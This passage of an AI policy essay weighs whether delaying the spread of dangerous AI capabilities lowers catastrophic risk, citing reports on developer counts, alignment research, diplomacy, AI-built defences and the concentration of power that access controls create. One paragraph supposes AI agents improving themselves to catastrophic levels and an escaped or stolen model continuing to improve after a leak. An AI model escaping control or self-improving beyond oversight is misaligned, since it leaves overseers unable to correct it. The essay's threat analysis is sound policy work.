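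The risk from having many developers depends on whether well-behaved systems can jointly contain a bad one. If they can, Fogelson and colleagues note, having many of them may be protective. If a single misaligned system is enough for catastrophe, the risk grows with the number of developers. If each developer independently has a 5% chance of building a misaligned system, the chance that at least one does is 40% with ten developers and 92% with fifty. Delay keeps the number of developers small for a while, but that changes the final outcome only if something else improves in the meantime.

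One use of a delay is alignment research, which would lower each developer's risk. If it cut that risk from 5% to 0.5%, ten developers together would be about as dangerous as one had been before, but fifty would still run a combined risk of 22%. So safety methods would have to improve at least as fast as the number of developers grows, and the later developers, who have the smallest budgets, would have to use them. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) argues that slowing the spread of dangerous abilities gives time to establish safety practices before more developers reach the frontier. But it also says that most safety practices take over two years to prepare, so a delay of several months would be too short for work that hadn't already begun. The leaders would also have to use their lead for safety work, because if they use it to build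 stronger models, they may build the first dangerous system themselves.

A delay could also give time to negotiate a wider agreement. Pilz and colleagues think a joint pause probably works only while few developers have the dangerous capability, and that a long pause would need global coordination and strict oversight of compute. The early part of any delay is therefore the most valuable for diplomacy.

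The most ambitious use of a delay is to have the leaders' AI build the defences. Leaders would have better models and enough chips to run many more copies of them, an advantage that could last even after the models stopped improving. Some fields may favour the attacker regardless. For example, Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a much better model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a fairly good protein model. Strong defences could also require AI systems to enter sensitive networks, read private messages or act without human approval. The plan also needs some success in alignment first, because a company can't safely put advanced models in charge of defence if it can't control them.

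A fast enough takeoff would undercut all three uses of a delay. Clymer and colleagues consider the possibility, which they call speculative, that AI agents could improve themselves to catastrophic levels within a year, with less than 100 times the compute of a frontier training run and help from only a few people. If that happened, a stolen or escaped model could keep improving after the leak, and regulators who had measured only its original abilities would overestimate how much time they had.

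### The power that a delay gives to the leaders

Controls that keep an ability from most people leave it with a few. Fogelson and colleagues expect that where more performance is always valuable, the companies or states with the most compute could dictate the terms on which everyone else uses AI, and keep the profits. Chip controls strengthen that position by removing competitors.

Access to the Mythos models shows this on a small scale. Under the programme described in CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic and the US government jointly decide who gets the least restricted access for testing power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers. There are good reasons to vet applicants, but most of the world's grids are outside the United States, and their operators now depend on a foreign company and its government for the best means of checking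 them. A list of thousands of known, unrepaired flaws would also be a formidable weapon for whoever held or stole it.

A universal regime would also restrict the leading companies, but it would give inspectors and intelligence agencies more power. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that such measures have enormous drawbacks. Nuclear nonproliferation, for example, took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Enforcing a training limit for that long could be even more intrusive, because the rules would apply to more people as training got cheaper.

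Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that wider access could reduce the concentration of power and strengthen defences against misuse, but they still recommend caution with the most extreme abilities until society has shown that it can withstand attacks. Bernardi and colleagues add that better adaptation would make open models safer to release. Outsiders can therefore judge whether a restriction has served its purpose by checking whether that adaptation has happened. For example, if a company withholds a hacking model until operators have repaired a published list of critical systems, anyone can check whether the repairs are done. Without such a condition, the people who benefit from the restriction also decide when it ends.
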